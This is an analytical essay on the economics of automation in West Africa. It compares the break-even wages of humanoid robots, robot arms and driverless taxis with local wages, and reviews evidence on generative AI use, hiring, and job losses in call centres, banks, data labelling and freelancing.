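Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, are the machines most likely to take over varied manual jobs, because they could in principle use the same tools and doorways as people. The Kuavo, a full-size Chinese model, cost about $46,000 in 2025, according to a Reuters investigation carried by SigmaLive as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*.

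Current humanoid robots are much slower than people. A staff member at a training centre in Liuzhou, China, told Reuters that the robots do simple tasks at 20 per cent of a person's speed or output. A maker of sewing robots puts the figure at 20 to 30 per cent in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), and its prototype took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table at a trade fair. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that UBTech, one of the largest makers, claims 30 to 50 per cent for its Walker S2 on a few tasks such as stacking boxes. The calculation below uses 30 per cent.

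The second machine is an ordinary robot arm that stacks cartons in a factory. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, values one year's installations, probably 2024's, at a record $16.7 billion. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. That implies about 540,000 robots in 2024, at an average of $31,000 each. A gripper, safety fence and installation might double the price. The speed estimate comes from a different job, hole-tapping, which a factory robot cut from 18 seconds to 12.9 at best, or about 1.4 times a person's speed, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

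The third machine is a cargo tricycle with a petrol engine and a driver. It uses no AI and carries as much as six porters.

Everything else in the table is an assumption. A firm in Accra or Lagos borrows at 25 per cent a year. The humanoid and the tricycle last five years and the arm lasts ten. Electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, and one technician paid $6,000 a year looks after ten robots.

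| | Humanoid | Robot arm | Tricycle and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ($) | 46,000 | 62,000 | 2,500 |
| Yearly loan payments ($) | 17,105 | 17,365 | 930 |
| Maintenance ($) | 4,600 | 3,100 | 500 |
| Power or fuel ($) | 240 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Supervisor or driver ($) | 600 | 600 | 1,380 |
| **Total per year ($)** | **22,545** | **21,865** | **4,010** |
| Useful hours per year | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,300 |
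| Speed relative to one person | 0.3 | 1.4 | 6 |
| **Break-even wage ($ per hour)** | **18.79** | **3.90** | **0.29** |

The humanoid costs about 47 times what the informal worker earns. Even if the maker gave it away, it would cost more than the worker, because power and supervision alone come to 70 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. The robot arm comes far closer to matching the worker's cost, but at a wage of 40 cents an hour, it would have to replace about 14 people at once to break even.

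A petrol tricycle is cheaper than porters when there is enough to carry and a road to drive on. Machines that cost less than manual workers have existed for a long time, and porters still have work partly because market lanes are too narrow and crowded for vehicles. If more traders bought tricycles, porters would lose work, but that would not be evidence that AI was replacing them.

When a machine becomes slightly cheaper than a self-employed porter, she can lower her price and keep working, so the break-even wage caps what own-account workers can earn.

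### Speed matters most

The next table varies one input at a time for the humanoid. The $20,000 price is Elon Musk's stated long-term target for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

| Change | Break-even wage ($) | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Works as fast as a person | 5.64 | 70 |
| Price falls to $20,000 | 8.56 | 54 |
| Works 6,000 hours a year instead of 4,000 | 12.59 | 33 |
| Interest rate is 8% instead of 25% | 14.13 | 25 |
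| Lasts ten years instead of five | 15.27 | 19 |
| Needs no supervision | 18.29 | 3 |
| Electricity is free | 18.59 | 1 |

Robot speed has the largest effect because the whole cost is divided by it and because it has the most room to improve. The whole cost is also divided by useful hours, but a year has only 8,760 hours. Expensive credit, which people often cite as the main protection for workers in poor countries, matters less than either. With the first four improvements combined, the break-even wage is $1.33, still above the average wage of even formal Gambian workers.

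The largest difference between countries is the wage. China's State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids and other robots for its power network and expects each robot to save between $74,000 and $119,000 a year in labour costs, according to state media reports cited by Reuters. The humanoid in the first table replaces 1,200 hours of human work a year, for which an informal worker in the Gambia would earn $480.

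By the same formula, the robot arm has to do the whole job of several people to pay for itself, while office software has to do only part of one person's job. If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and needs no installation, it pays for itself by doing 17 per cent of the work of a private-sector employee in The Gambia, who earns about 62 cents an hour, or $1,400 a year. A public employee earns nearly twice as much, so 9 per cent is enough.

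### How fast prices are falling

Average prices exaggerate how quickly humanoids are getting cheaper. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, sold its humanoids for an average of nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023 and 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots*. But its newer models are smaller and weaker. The G1, which sells from 99,000 yuan, is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. The cheapest humanoid on the market is a 94-centimetre toy for teaching programming, which costs just under 10,000 yuan, or about $1,500.

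The Kuavo gives a better comparison because it stayed full-size. Its price fell by about 26 per cent between 2024 and 2025, from 414,000 to 308,000 yuan. Reuters reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects the average humanoid price to fall by 15 per cent in 2026 and then recover a little.

The formula can also be solved for the price at which a humanoid would compete. If it worked as fast as a person for 4,000 hours a year, it could be priced at up to about $1,600 to match a wage of 40 cents an hour, or $6,700 to match a dollar an hour. If the Kuavo's price kept falling by 26 per cent a year, it would reach $6,700 around 2032 and $1,600 around 2037. At 15 per cent a year, it would reach them around 2037 and 2046. These dates are probably too early, since few products' prices fall that fast for that long, and $1,600 is roughly the price of a small motorcycle.

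Car makers still find simpler machines more useful than humanoid robots. BMW has tested humanoids at its plant in South Carolina, and one of its managers says they are slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong, who directs a research centre on industry at MIT, calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". The car maker Geely told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles do all the key tasks on its assembly line.

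Service robots are spreading faster. According to the IFR, companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24 per cent more than the year before, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. This group includes the robots whose work is most like a porter's or a delivery rider's. The same price limits apply to them. A delivery robot that lasted five years and replaced exactly one rider earning 40 cents an hour could cost no more than about $1,600.

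### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have come closer than any other robot to matching the cost of a manual worker. Human drivers in China are already under pressure. Huxiu's *一台没有方向盘的车，撞上了一群靠方向盘吃饭的人* (2026) puts the costs of an electric ride-hailing car in Kunming at 1 yuan per kilometre before the driver earns anything. Depreciation and the platform's commission are the largest items, at 0.25 yuan each. Tesla's target for its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, is 0.84 yuan per kilometre.

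Passengers today pay far more than that target. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, with 45 of the cars registered in the state. Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) cites a broker's estimate that fares are $1.50 to $2 a mile for trips of three to eight miles, compared with a target cost of 20 cents. The fare has to cover cleaning, charging, repairs and remote staff as well as the car.

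Chinese operators have published more of their costs. *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业* (AutocarMax, 2026) reproduces estimates by the broker Shenwan Hongyuan in which each new generation of Baidu's driverless taxi comes closer to making a profit.

| Baidu taxi | Price (yuan) | Daily cost (yuan) | Daily income (yuan) | Daily result (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth generation | 480,000 | 575 | 240 | −335 |
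| Sixth generation | 200,000 | 294 | 288 | −6 |
| Seventh generation | 180,000 | 254 | 320 | +66 |

Part of the improvement comes from assuming that fares rise from 1.5 to 2 yuan per kilometre across the three rows. Pony.ai, a rival, already earns enough from each car in Shenzhen and Guangzhou to cover its running costs. One remote operator there now watches 30 cars instead of 20, and the self-driving equipment costs 70 per cent less than in the previous generation.

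Baidu's service passed 250,000 rides a week in October 2026. China's ride-hailing drivers complete about 30.8 million orders a day, or about 860 for every Baidu ride.

Cheap used cars protect taxi drivers in West African cities such as Accra and Lagos from automation as much as low wages do. Baidu's sixth-generation driverless taxi costs about $30,500. If a local driver uses an imported second-hand car worth $7,000, the extra $23,500, borrowed at 25 per cent over five years, costs about $8,700 a year. A driver who works 3,000 hours a year at a dollar an hour earns $3,000, and even two drivers who share the car earn only $6,000 between them. If the local taxi were instead a new electric car worth 150,000 yuan, as in the Kunming calculation, the extra cost would be about $3,000 a year, almost the same as one driver's earnings.

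Automating minibuses and motorcycle taxis would save even less. A minibus driver's pay is spread over 15 or more passengers and adds only a few cents to each fare, and someone would still have to collect the money and call out the route. A motorcycle taxi has an advantage in heavy traffic that a driverless car cannot match, however low its price.

### Robots in Africa and the forecast of 2018

Africa has very few industrial robots. According to ODI (2018), a briefing by a London development institute, the continent bought about 0.2 per cent of the robots sold in 2015, although it had about 3 per cent of the world's GDP. If that share still held in 2025, African factories would have bought about 1,200 of the 600,000 robots installed worldwide.

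The world average is now 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, and South Korea has 1,066. Ghana's towns have roughly a million people in manufacturing, so Ghana would need about 15,000 robots to reach the average. Most of these people sew, cook or weld in small workshops, where nobody would install a robot.

The ODI briefing is the best-known attempt to estimate when robots will become cheaper than African workers. In it, Karishma Banga and Dirk Willem te Velde compared the cost of operating a robot with the cost of labour in furniture making, and projected both forward. They forecast that robots in the United States would become cheaper than American workers in 2023 and cheaper than Kenyan workers in 2033. Robots in Kenya would become cheaper than Kenyan workers in 2034. CGTN Africa reported a parallel forecast for Ethiopia of between 2038 and 2042. The forecasts reflect robot costs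 that are falling by 5 to 6 per cent a year in rich countries and wages that are rising in developing countries, as Banga describes in *Digitalization and the future of industrialization in Africa*.

The robot arm from the first table allows a rough check. In 2026, it breaks even at a wage of $3.90 an hour. If its cost falls by 5.5 per cent a year and wages rise by 5 per cent, it becomes cheaper than a formal worker earning $1 an hour around 2039, five years after ODI's date for Kenya, and cheaper than an informal worker earning 40 cents around 2048. If wages do not rise in dollar terms, the dates move to about 2050 and 2066.

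That last condition is realistic for Nigeria, because the naira has lost most of its value against the dollar since 2018. A Nigerian firm pays its workers in naira but buys robots in dollars, so each devaluation makes robots more expensive relative to workers.

The 2018 forecast also covers a narrow group, since its dates for Kenya refer to formal labour, as Banga notes in *Using digital technology to become globally competitive*. A carpenter who makes beds by the roadside usually earns less than a furniture factory's staff, so a robot would become cheaper than him later. The forecast therefore fits the formal manual workers whom both claims leave out better than informal ones.

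Large factories could still buy robots well before 2039. Suppose a foreign-owned bottling plant borrows at 8 per cent, runs its robot arm for 7,000 hours a year and uses it to do the work of three people. The break-even wage falls to about 68 cents an hour, below the average formal wage. Some of the best-paid packers and loaders in West African factories may already cost more than a machine.

### Crowds, dust and power cuts

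The calculations so far assume that the robot works as well in Accra as in the factory where its maker tested it, but it would probably do much worse. Humanoids run on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and researchers told Reuters that a robot trained at one workstation may fail when the object, lighting, angle or surface changes. A porter in a busy market faces all of these changes on a single trip, along with wet ground, steps and people pushing past her.

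Lou Lingtong, who runs the sewing-robot firm Aitu, told Xinhua that handling cloth is like picking up tofu, because too much force spoils it and too little lets it slip. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97 per cent of the time, but only for a single type of fabric and garment. In Chinese pharmacies, robots made by Galbot pick the right product from a shelf more than 95 per cent of the time. That is good enough where a pharmacist can pick up a dropped box, but a porter who dropped one load of eggs in twenty would soon lose their customers.

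Dust and reflections also interfere with robots' cameras, according to Xinhua, and long hours wear out their parts. A broken robot in Accra may be out of use until a part arrives from China. If it were out of use for two months a year, its break-even wage would rise by a fifth.

Power cuts affect the break-even wage more through lost working hours than through the price of electricity. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on one charge. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, but the spare still needs charging. If outages halved the humanoid's useful hours, its break-even wage would double to about $37.

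Small, varied jobs further raise the cost of each hour of robot work. A mason in Lagos may lay blocks, plaster a wall and repair a neighbour's step in one day, so a machine that only lays blocks would stand idle for most of it. If the robot arm had 500 hours of suitable work a year instead of 4,000, its break-even wage would rise from $3.90 to about $30. Renting spreads the cost over many customers, but Chinese firms still charge $440 to $600 a day to rent out a dancing humanoid robot, more than a hundred times what a porter earns in a day.

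Domestic workers have similar protection. Fortune (2026) describes a Beijing cleaning service whose robot folds clothes and changes bin bags in customers' homes. A human cleaner comes with it, and one customer found it too big to move around a small home. Rooms in Accra's shared compound houses are often even smaller.

### Why manual work might still go first

The forecasts above assume that robots will improve gradually. The best argument for the manual-informal claim is that they will improve suddenly, because their hardware is already fairly good and the software holding them back can improve suddenly. Once one robot can carry a sack across a crowded market, its maker can copy the skill to every other robot at almost no cost. Speed affects the break-even wage more than any other input, so a single advance in AI that makes robots faster could lower that wage more than ten years of falling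 prices.

The main obstacle to such an advance is data. Reuters cites industry estimates that about 500,000 hours of good training data exist, while robots with general physical skills would need 100 million, 200 times as much. China expects to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, and if each recorded 1,000 hours in a year, they would collect 100 million hours. Much of that would be useless, since even an experienced trainer in Liuzhou needs about 50 attempts to get one usable movement. Still, the calculation suggests that the gap could close within years rather than decades. The staff member who put the robots at 20 per cent of human speed thought they might catch up in two or three years.

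Oversupply in China may bring cheap robots to Africa sooner than African demand alone would. China has more than 150 humanoid companies, which can make far more robots than they can sell, and in July 2026 the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids. Makers with unsold stock will look for buyers elsewhere. Gasgoo reports that dealers in China already sell off second-hand research robots by the carload. West Africans buy many used cars and clothes from richer countries, and they could import used robots in the same way.

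Driverless vehicles could be the first machines to come into wide use. In the imaginary city of 1,000 workers, 63 of the 70 drivers and machine operators are informal, and they outnumber formal clerks by more than three to one. If driverless cars or vans became cheap enough to deliver goods on main roads, they could displace more people than chatbots do in offices. That would require a much cheaper car than any on sale today and permission from each government. Even in China, an operator needs new approval for each city it enters.

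Larger firms could also take work from artisans with plain machines. A factory that makes concrete blocks, bread or bed frames can undersell a man who makes them by hand, so he loses customers without competing directly with a robot. This is probably the most common way machines affect informal workers, and it does not depend on whether the artisan could afford a machine. But most such factories need little or no AI, so only part of the loss would support the claim. People who make standard goods would also lose more customers than those who repair things or work to order.

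### Robots in other countries

Workers in Ghana can lose work to robots in other countries. If robots sew clothes more cheaply in China, a dressmaker in Kumasi may lose customers to imports. Local interest rates, power cuts and crowded streets may deter automation in Ghana, but they do not protect her from imports, so her exposure depends on the break-even wage in China.

Aitu estimates that its sewing robot pays for itself in about 18 months, and several Chinese clothing manufacturers are testing it. A robot that works day and night at a quarter of a person's speed does six hours' worth of human work a day, or about 2,700 hours over 18 months at 300 working days a year. If a Chinese garment worker costs $5 an hour, the robot pays for itself in that time only if it costs less than about $13,500, including upkeep. For now it mostly loads cloth into sewing machines, and Lou expects robots that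 cooperate on several tasks to spread only between 2028 and 2030.

The effect on a dressmaker could still be large. Suppose sewing accounts for a fifth of the price of an imported school uniform, and robots halve the cost of sewing. The uniform becomes 10 per cent cheaper. If she cuts her own price by the same proportion, and cloth and thread took up half of her old price, her income from each uniform falls by 20 per cent. This counts as displacement, even though the machine is thousands of kilometres away, because it does sewing she would have done.

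The best evidence on robots abroad comes from Mexico, which sells much of its factory output to the United States. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) compared Mexican municipalities between 2004 and 2014 by how much their exports depended on American industries that were adopting robots. One more robot per thousand American workers lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. American firms added about half a robot per thousand workers over those years, so the actual effect was probably a little over 3 per cent.

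Exports suffered, but total wage employment did not. Overall manufacturing employment did not change either, because gains in some areas offset losses in others. Artuc and colleagues explain that the losses came where local jobs were easier to automate.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, found worse effects in Mexican data from 1990 to 2015. He measured each area's exposure to American robots from its initial mix of export industries, and found that the robots reduced local employment by cutting exports. Both studies found that robots reduced exports, but their results for jobs differ, perhaps because Faber's longer period gave firms more time to close plants or open new ones elsewhere.

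Mexico's experience applies only partly to West Africa. Ghana and Nigeria mainly export oil, gold and cocoa, so they have few export factories that could lose jobs to robots in the United States. They may lose more from factories that never open. Banga warns that new industries may stay in rich countries, and cites earlier research in which nearly a third of surveyed light-manufacturing firms in China preferred new technology to moving abroad when wages rose.

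Some early cases of production returning to rich countries did not last, however. One of Banga's examples is Adidas, which made shoes in a highly automated German factory. In 2019 the company announced that it would close the factory and use some of its technology at suppliers in Asia.

Cheaper imports threaten informal workers more directly than lost exports do. About one in six workers in the imaginary city is an informal maker or repairer, and many of them sew or build things that a factory abroad could ship. They already compete with second-hand clothes and imported furniture. They survive by fitting garments to the customer, copying local styles, repairing what people own and accepting payment in instalments. Robots in Zhejiang would make plain shirts cheaper, and could push more dressmakers from sewing uniforms into alterations and made-to-measure clothes, which customers still need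 someone nearby to do.

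## Observed use, hiring and layoffs: what has happened so far

Any displacement of workers in West African cities so far has probably come from software, because a clerk's employer can try a chatbot for free, while a robot that could replace a porter costs far more than the porter earns. AI companies publish data on who uses their products, and several groups of researchers have looked for effects on hiring. Much of the evidence on jobs comes from Kenya, South Africa and South Asia, so it applies to Lagos or Accra only by analogy.

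### How many people use generative AI

Microsoft estimates that 10.1 per cent of working-age Nigerians used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. TechCentral, a South African news site, compares this with 8.7 per cent in Kenya, 23.1 per cent in South Africa and less than 8 per cent in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a world average of 17.8 per cent.

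Microsoft estimates generative AI use from anonymised records of activity on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. The adjustments probably matter most where people go online by phone rather than on a Windows computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft has too little data on many countries in sub-Saharan Africa and gives them the regional average. The published figure for a small West African country may therefore reflect use in neighbouring countries rather than its own.

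By contrast, a July 2025 survey found that 42.1 per cent of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share in the world (Kanali 2025, *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use*). South Africa came eighth with 34.3 per cent, and Nigeria was in the top 20 (The Citizen, *Kenya ranked the world's top user of ChatGPT*).

The survey counts only internet users, which explains part of the difference. But the two Kenyan figures are consistent only if about one in five working-age Kenyans is online, and Microsoft puts internet access across the Global South at 66 per cent. The survey also finds ChatGPT use six times as common among South African internet users as among Japanese ones, while Microsoft ranks South Africa 46th and Japan 48th for AI use. Surveys like this one probably reach mainly young, urban people who spend a lot of time online. If so,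 the 42 per cent figure describes students and office staff in Nairobi fairly well, but not Kenyans as a whole.

Poorer countries use AI even less than their mix of jobs would predict. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates from website traffic that nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, against 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. The rate in high-income countries was thus 36 times that in low-income ones, although exposure to AI is only about three times as high.

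Companies disagree about whether the gap in AI use between countries is closing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia since July 2023. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that use rose faster in parts of Africa than elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft estimates that the gap between the Global North and South widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's researchers see "no evidence that low use countries are catching up", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. Each company measures something different. OpenAI's country data cover only ChatGPT and exclude accounts managed by organisations, such as those a bank buys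 for its staff.

Much of this use has nothing to do with work. The worldwide share is 70 per cent, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI study reveals 70% of ChatGPT use is unrelated to work* (2025), so the proportion of Nigerians who use AI to earn a living must be well below 10 per cent.

### Does use match predicted exposure?

Exposure indices rank clerks, programmers and other cognitive workers highest. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* compares these predictions with actual use, based on a week of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from November 2025. Anthropic had already sorted the conversations by O\*NET task, and World Bank staff linked the tasks to occupations and countries. Occupations with high predicted exposure generally showed high use, and very few had high exposure with low use or low exposure with high use. Managers were the main exception, with high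 exposure and fairly little use.

In middle-income countries, computing occupations accounted for 48 per cent of Claude use and teaching for 24 per cent. The World Bank staff left out low-income countries because they had too few observations, so the comparison does not cover Bamako or Niamey. Use is also low in Nigeria, which scores about 0.2 on Anthropic's usage index, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Economic Index*. A score of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use matches its share of the world's working-age people.

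The occupation labels describe the task, whatever the user's own job. A student in Ibadan who asks Claude to fix her programming homework adds to the total for computing professionals, and one who asks about photosynthesis may well add to the total for teachers. Using AI for coursework is more common in the poorest countries than in richer ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and the news site Condia reports that education leads AI adoption in Nigeria. The Bank's comparison confirms that people bring cognitive tasks to chatbots, as the indices predict, but it is weaker evidence that workers in the matching occupations do so.

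Anthropic's *Economic Index* finds that people in low-use countries are also more likely to hand over a whole task to the chatbot, after adjusting for the kinds of task they bring. People in high-use countries more often work back and forth with it, which is further from automation.

### AI in firms

The World Bank surveyed formal firms with five or more workers in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand, and in the United States for comparison. The Nigerian sample had 777 firms. The table shows the percentage of firms using AI in 2026, with the six developing countries averaged.

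| Firm size | Chatbots, six countries | Chatbots, US | Agents or process automation, six countries | Agents or process automation, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers | 17 | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| 20 or more workers | 27 | 51 | 14 | 42 |
| All | 20 | 34 | 10 | 24 |

Small firms in these countries use AI slightly less than small American firms do. The gap is much larger among larger firms, and widest for software that carries out a process by itself, the kind most likely to replace a clerk. The large offices where most formal clerks work have so far mostly bought, or allowed, AI that assists workers.

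Among Nigerian firms that still keep their records mainly by hand, 21 per cent use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier but cannot search a ledger that has not been entered into it, so paper records probably still protect bookkeepers more than secretaries.

The survey leaves out informal firms and any business with fewer than five workers. More than half of all workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the survey covers firms that employ only a minority of workers there.

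### Vacancies after ChatGPT

Online job advertisements give an early sign of displacement, because firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The World Bank describes a study by Huang and colleagues that tracked advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for roles that AI could more easily take over fell sharply in high-income economies. In the other economies, the fall was small and could have been due to chance.

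Part of the reason is that poorer countries have adopted AI more slowly and have fewer jobs open to automation. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts the share of such jobs at 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. Effects in some places are sharper than the averages suggest. A study of job advertisements in China from 2018 to 2024 found the largest losses in entry-level and well-paid jobs in the bigger and richer cities.

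The South Asian evidence is the most useful for West Africa because it separates local firms from foreign ones. World Bank researchers studied 196,202 firms and found that a firm at the 75th percentile of AI exposure cut its job advertisements by 1.6 per cent relative to one at the 25th. The drop was larger among multinationals' affiliates and smaller among local firms without foreign customers. Monthly listings for the most exposed white-collar jobs that AI could readily do fell by about 20 per cent. Multinationals can move work between countries more easily, and they adopt AI sooner. If the pattern holds in Accra, a foreign company's support office would cut hiring before a Ghanaian bank.

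The strongest evidence on young workers comes from the United States, where researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab used payroll records to follow people aged 22 to 25. According to AfricaBusiness.com's *Africa's AI Productivity Push Needs a Talent-Pipeline Strategy* (2026), their August 2026 update found that this group's employment in highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work rather than assist with it.

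WeeTracker's *The Jobs AI Will Replace First In Africa* (2026) cites an earlier Stanford figure of 13 per cent and says older colleagues in the same fields gained jobs. That would explain how the number of American software developers could rise by 8.5 per cent in 2025, as Microsoft reports, while young people found it harder to get started.

The Stanford researchers call their findings descriptive and do not attribute the whole gap to AI. The main objection is in the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, one of the 2026 papers on exposure scores. If the decline began before the technology spread, something else started it, plausibly interest rates or a slump in technology hiring. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the same loss would not follow in Lagos, where larger firms use AI much less.

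### Call centres

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that service had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people again. Ahmed (2026), in *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector*, uses the case to argue that AI handles predictable requests and leaves the unusual and sensitive ones to people.

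By Klarna's own figures, its AI assistant handled nearly 3,300 conversations a month for each agent it replaced, or roughly one every three minutes of a working day. Agents often handle several chats at once, but the assistant was probably taking the short and simple ones.

Managers in South Africa describe the same division of labour. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that AI is taking over routine calls and leaving human agents with problems that take longer to solve, while the outsourcing sector grows fast.

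AI can displace workers even when employment grows in this way. In one trial that the World Bank cites, an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' output by 15 per cent. With the same gain, a call centre with 1,000 agents and a price elasticity of 0.5 would need only about 930, by the formula in the first section. If foreign clients also sent 10 per cent more work to the country, the call centre would employ about 1,025 people and report growth. Without AI it would have employed 1,100, so AI would have displaced about 75 jobs, although no existing worker would have lost one.

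Studies cited by the World Bank disagree on whether AI has increased or reduced the services that rich countries buy from developing ones overall, and some found no measurable effect. Across low- and middle-income countries, the share of employment in the industries most exposed to AI rose between 2012 and 2023, but ChatGPT existed for only the last year or so of that period.

### Banks

The most specific claim about African bank jobs concerns Kenya, where about 1,000 bank positions have reportedly gone as AI systems improved efficiency. Speakers presented evidence for this at a webinar that the UN Economic Commission for Africa co-hosted in February 2026, which Vermeulen summarises in *AI and Jobs in Africa*. The summary names no banks and gives no dates. It also attributes the losses to "banking sector digitisation", which covers mobile apps and online account opening as well as AI.

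In the *Global Automation Atlas*, AI was essential to only 24 per cent of the bank-teller tasks that technology could take over in lower-middle-income countries such as Kenya. If job losses followed the same proportions, AI would account for about 240 of the 1,000 positions and ordinary software for the rest. This is only a rough guide, because the Atlas measures what technology could do, not which technology banks have adopted. A bank may have bought AI for its back office and nothing new for its counters.

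Timing also makes it hard to attribute layoffs to AI. Ndege, a reporter for the news site TechCabal, wrote in *How AI is breaking banking's old employment model* (2026) that AI threatens to rewrite banking jobs in Kenya and most other African markets. Four days later, in *Kenyan companies cut jobs after 15-month hiring streak* (2026), Ndege reported that Kenyan businesses had cut jobs in May because demand was weakening and costs were rising. A bank that cut staff that month had reasons to do so whether or not it used AI, and could give shareholders the reason they would receive better.

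In *AI and the Shrinking Career Ladder* (allAfrica, 2026), columnist Timi Olubiyi describes replacing an expired debit card at a Nigerian bank branch without dealing with an employee. A machine checked Olubiyi's identity records and printed the card on the spot. The machine may use AI to match a face to a photograph, but looking up a record and printing a card need only ordinary software. Olubiyi infers that banks may need fewer people for routine services, but does not claim that this bank has dismissed anyone.

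Nigerian banks have also been operating through a currency crisis. The naira's fall raises the price of imported software and strains customers' finances, so it could both slow automation and cut hiring. A fall in teller numbers alone could not show whether automation or the currency crisis was the cause. Comparing branches of the same bank that received a new system early with those that received it late would come much closer to separating the two.

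Forecasts are often treated as evidence of what has already happened. WeeTracker describes an online calculator that gives a bank teller in Lagos a 74 per cent personal risk. The score combines judgements about technology, costs and regulation, and does not use data on tellers' actual job losses.

### Data labelling

Data labellers mark up images, text and recordings so that AI developers can train models on them. One of the largest documented layoffs in African digital work was among these workers.

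In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Most of them worked on a single content and data annotation contract that Meta was ending. The notices outnumber the reported job losses in the whole Kenyan banking sector.

The available accounts suggest that a dispute between the firm, its client and its workers led to the layoffs, rather than automation. The workers had reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses and reported seeing graphic and private material, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database. The entry raises the possibility that the layoffs were retaliation, but the fact that they followed the workers' reports does not prove it. Kamau (2026),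 in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*, adds that Meta and former Sama employees had already fought in court for years over pay, working conditions and mental health support. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative, according to Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

These accounts don't show that automation made it easier for Meta to leave, though it could have, since language models can now do some labelling and moderation. For the cognitive-formal claim, Sama's workers count as formal cognitive workers who lost their jobs, but not as workers displaced by AI. The case shows a different risk, that one foreign client can end a thousand jobs with a single decision.

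### Freelancers, designers and translators

Online freelancers are the informal cognitive workers whose losses researchers can measure best, because platforms record every contract. In Betai and Chen's study, outsourced service positions fell by 39 per cent on average after ChatGPT's release and the total value of contracts fell by 48 per cent, which implies that the average contract shrank by about 15 per cent. At those rates, a translator in Lagos who used to win ten contracts a month at $50 each would now win about six at about $43 each, and her monthly income would fall from $500 to about $260. The averages cover freelancers in many countries and trades, so a Nigerian translator's real loss could be much larger or smaller.

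The World Bank notes that the studies finding negative effects on outsourcing come from online platforms of this kind. This is probably because clients on these platforms often buy a single task, such as a translated page, a logo or a product description, so a chatbot that can do the task can replace the whole contract. A call-centre agent's employer, by contrast, pays for a bundle of tasks, some of which AI cannot do.

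allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026) argues that AI lets one person deliver more, which could help Kenyans sell accounting, research and design directly to foreign clients. But few of the freelancers in Betai and Chen's study had moved up to this kind of work.

There is less evidence about local work of the same kind. Olubiyi warns that AI may do in minutes the work of designers and photographers who live on routine designs and portraits, and considers this already apparent in Nigeria. This is one columnist's observation, without numbers. The World Bank's survey gives it some indirect support, since firms use AI to draft and translate text, among other tasks. If an office in Ikeja uses AI to translate its letters instead of paying a translator, payroll records would probably not show the lost work, because the translator was probably never on a payroll.

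### Riders, porters and machines

Firms in the World Bank's survey use AI to summarise information, draft and translate text, and deal with customers, none of which involves carrying, building or driving. The displacement the report describes in poorer countries is also concentrated in business outsourcing, computing services and other white-collar work. This is weak evidence against the claim that manual informal work is exposed to AI, because the underlying studies mostly rely on online job advertisements, and informal jobs such as carrying goods in a market are rarely advertised online.

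Work at the port of Apapa in Lagos still depends heavily on human labour, according to Olubiyi, while other countries already run automated terminals. Dock workers often have formal contracts, so replacing them with cranes would displace formal manual workers, whom neither claim covers. The rough estimate of 1,200 industrial robots a year for all of Africa also suggests that robots are going to factories rather than into street work.

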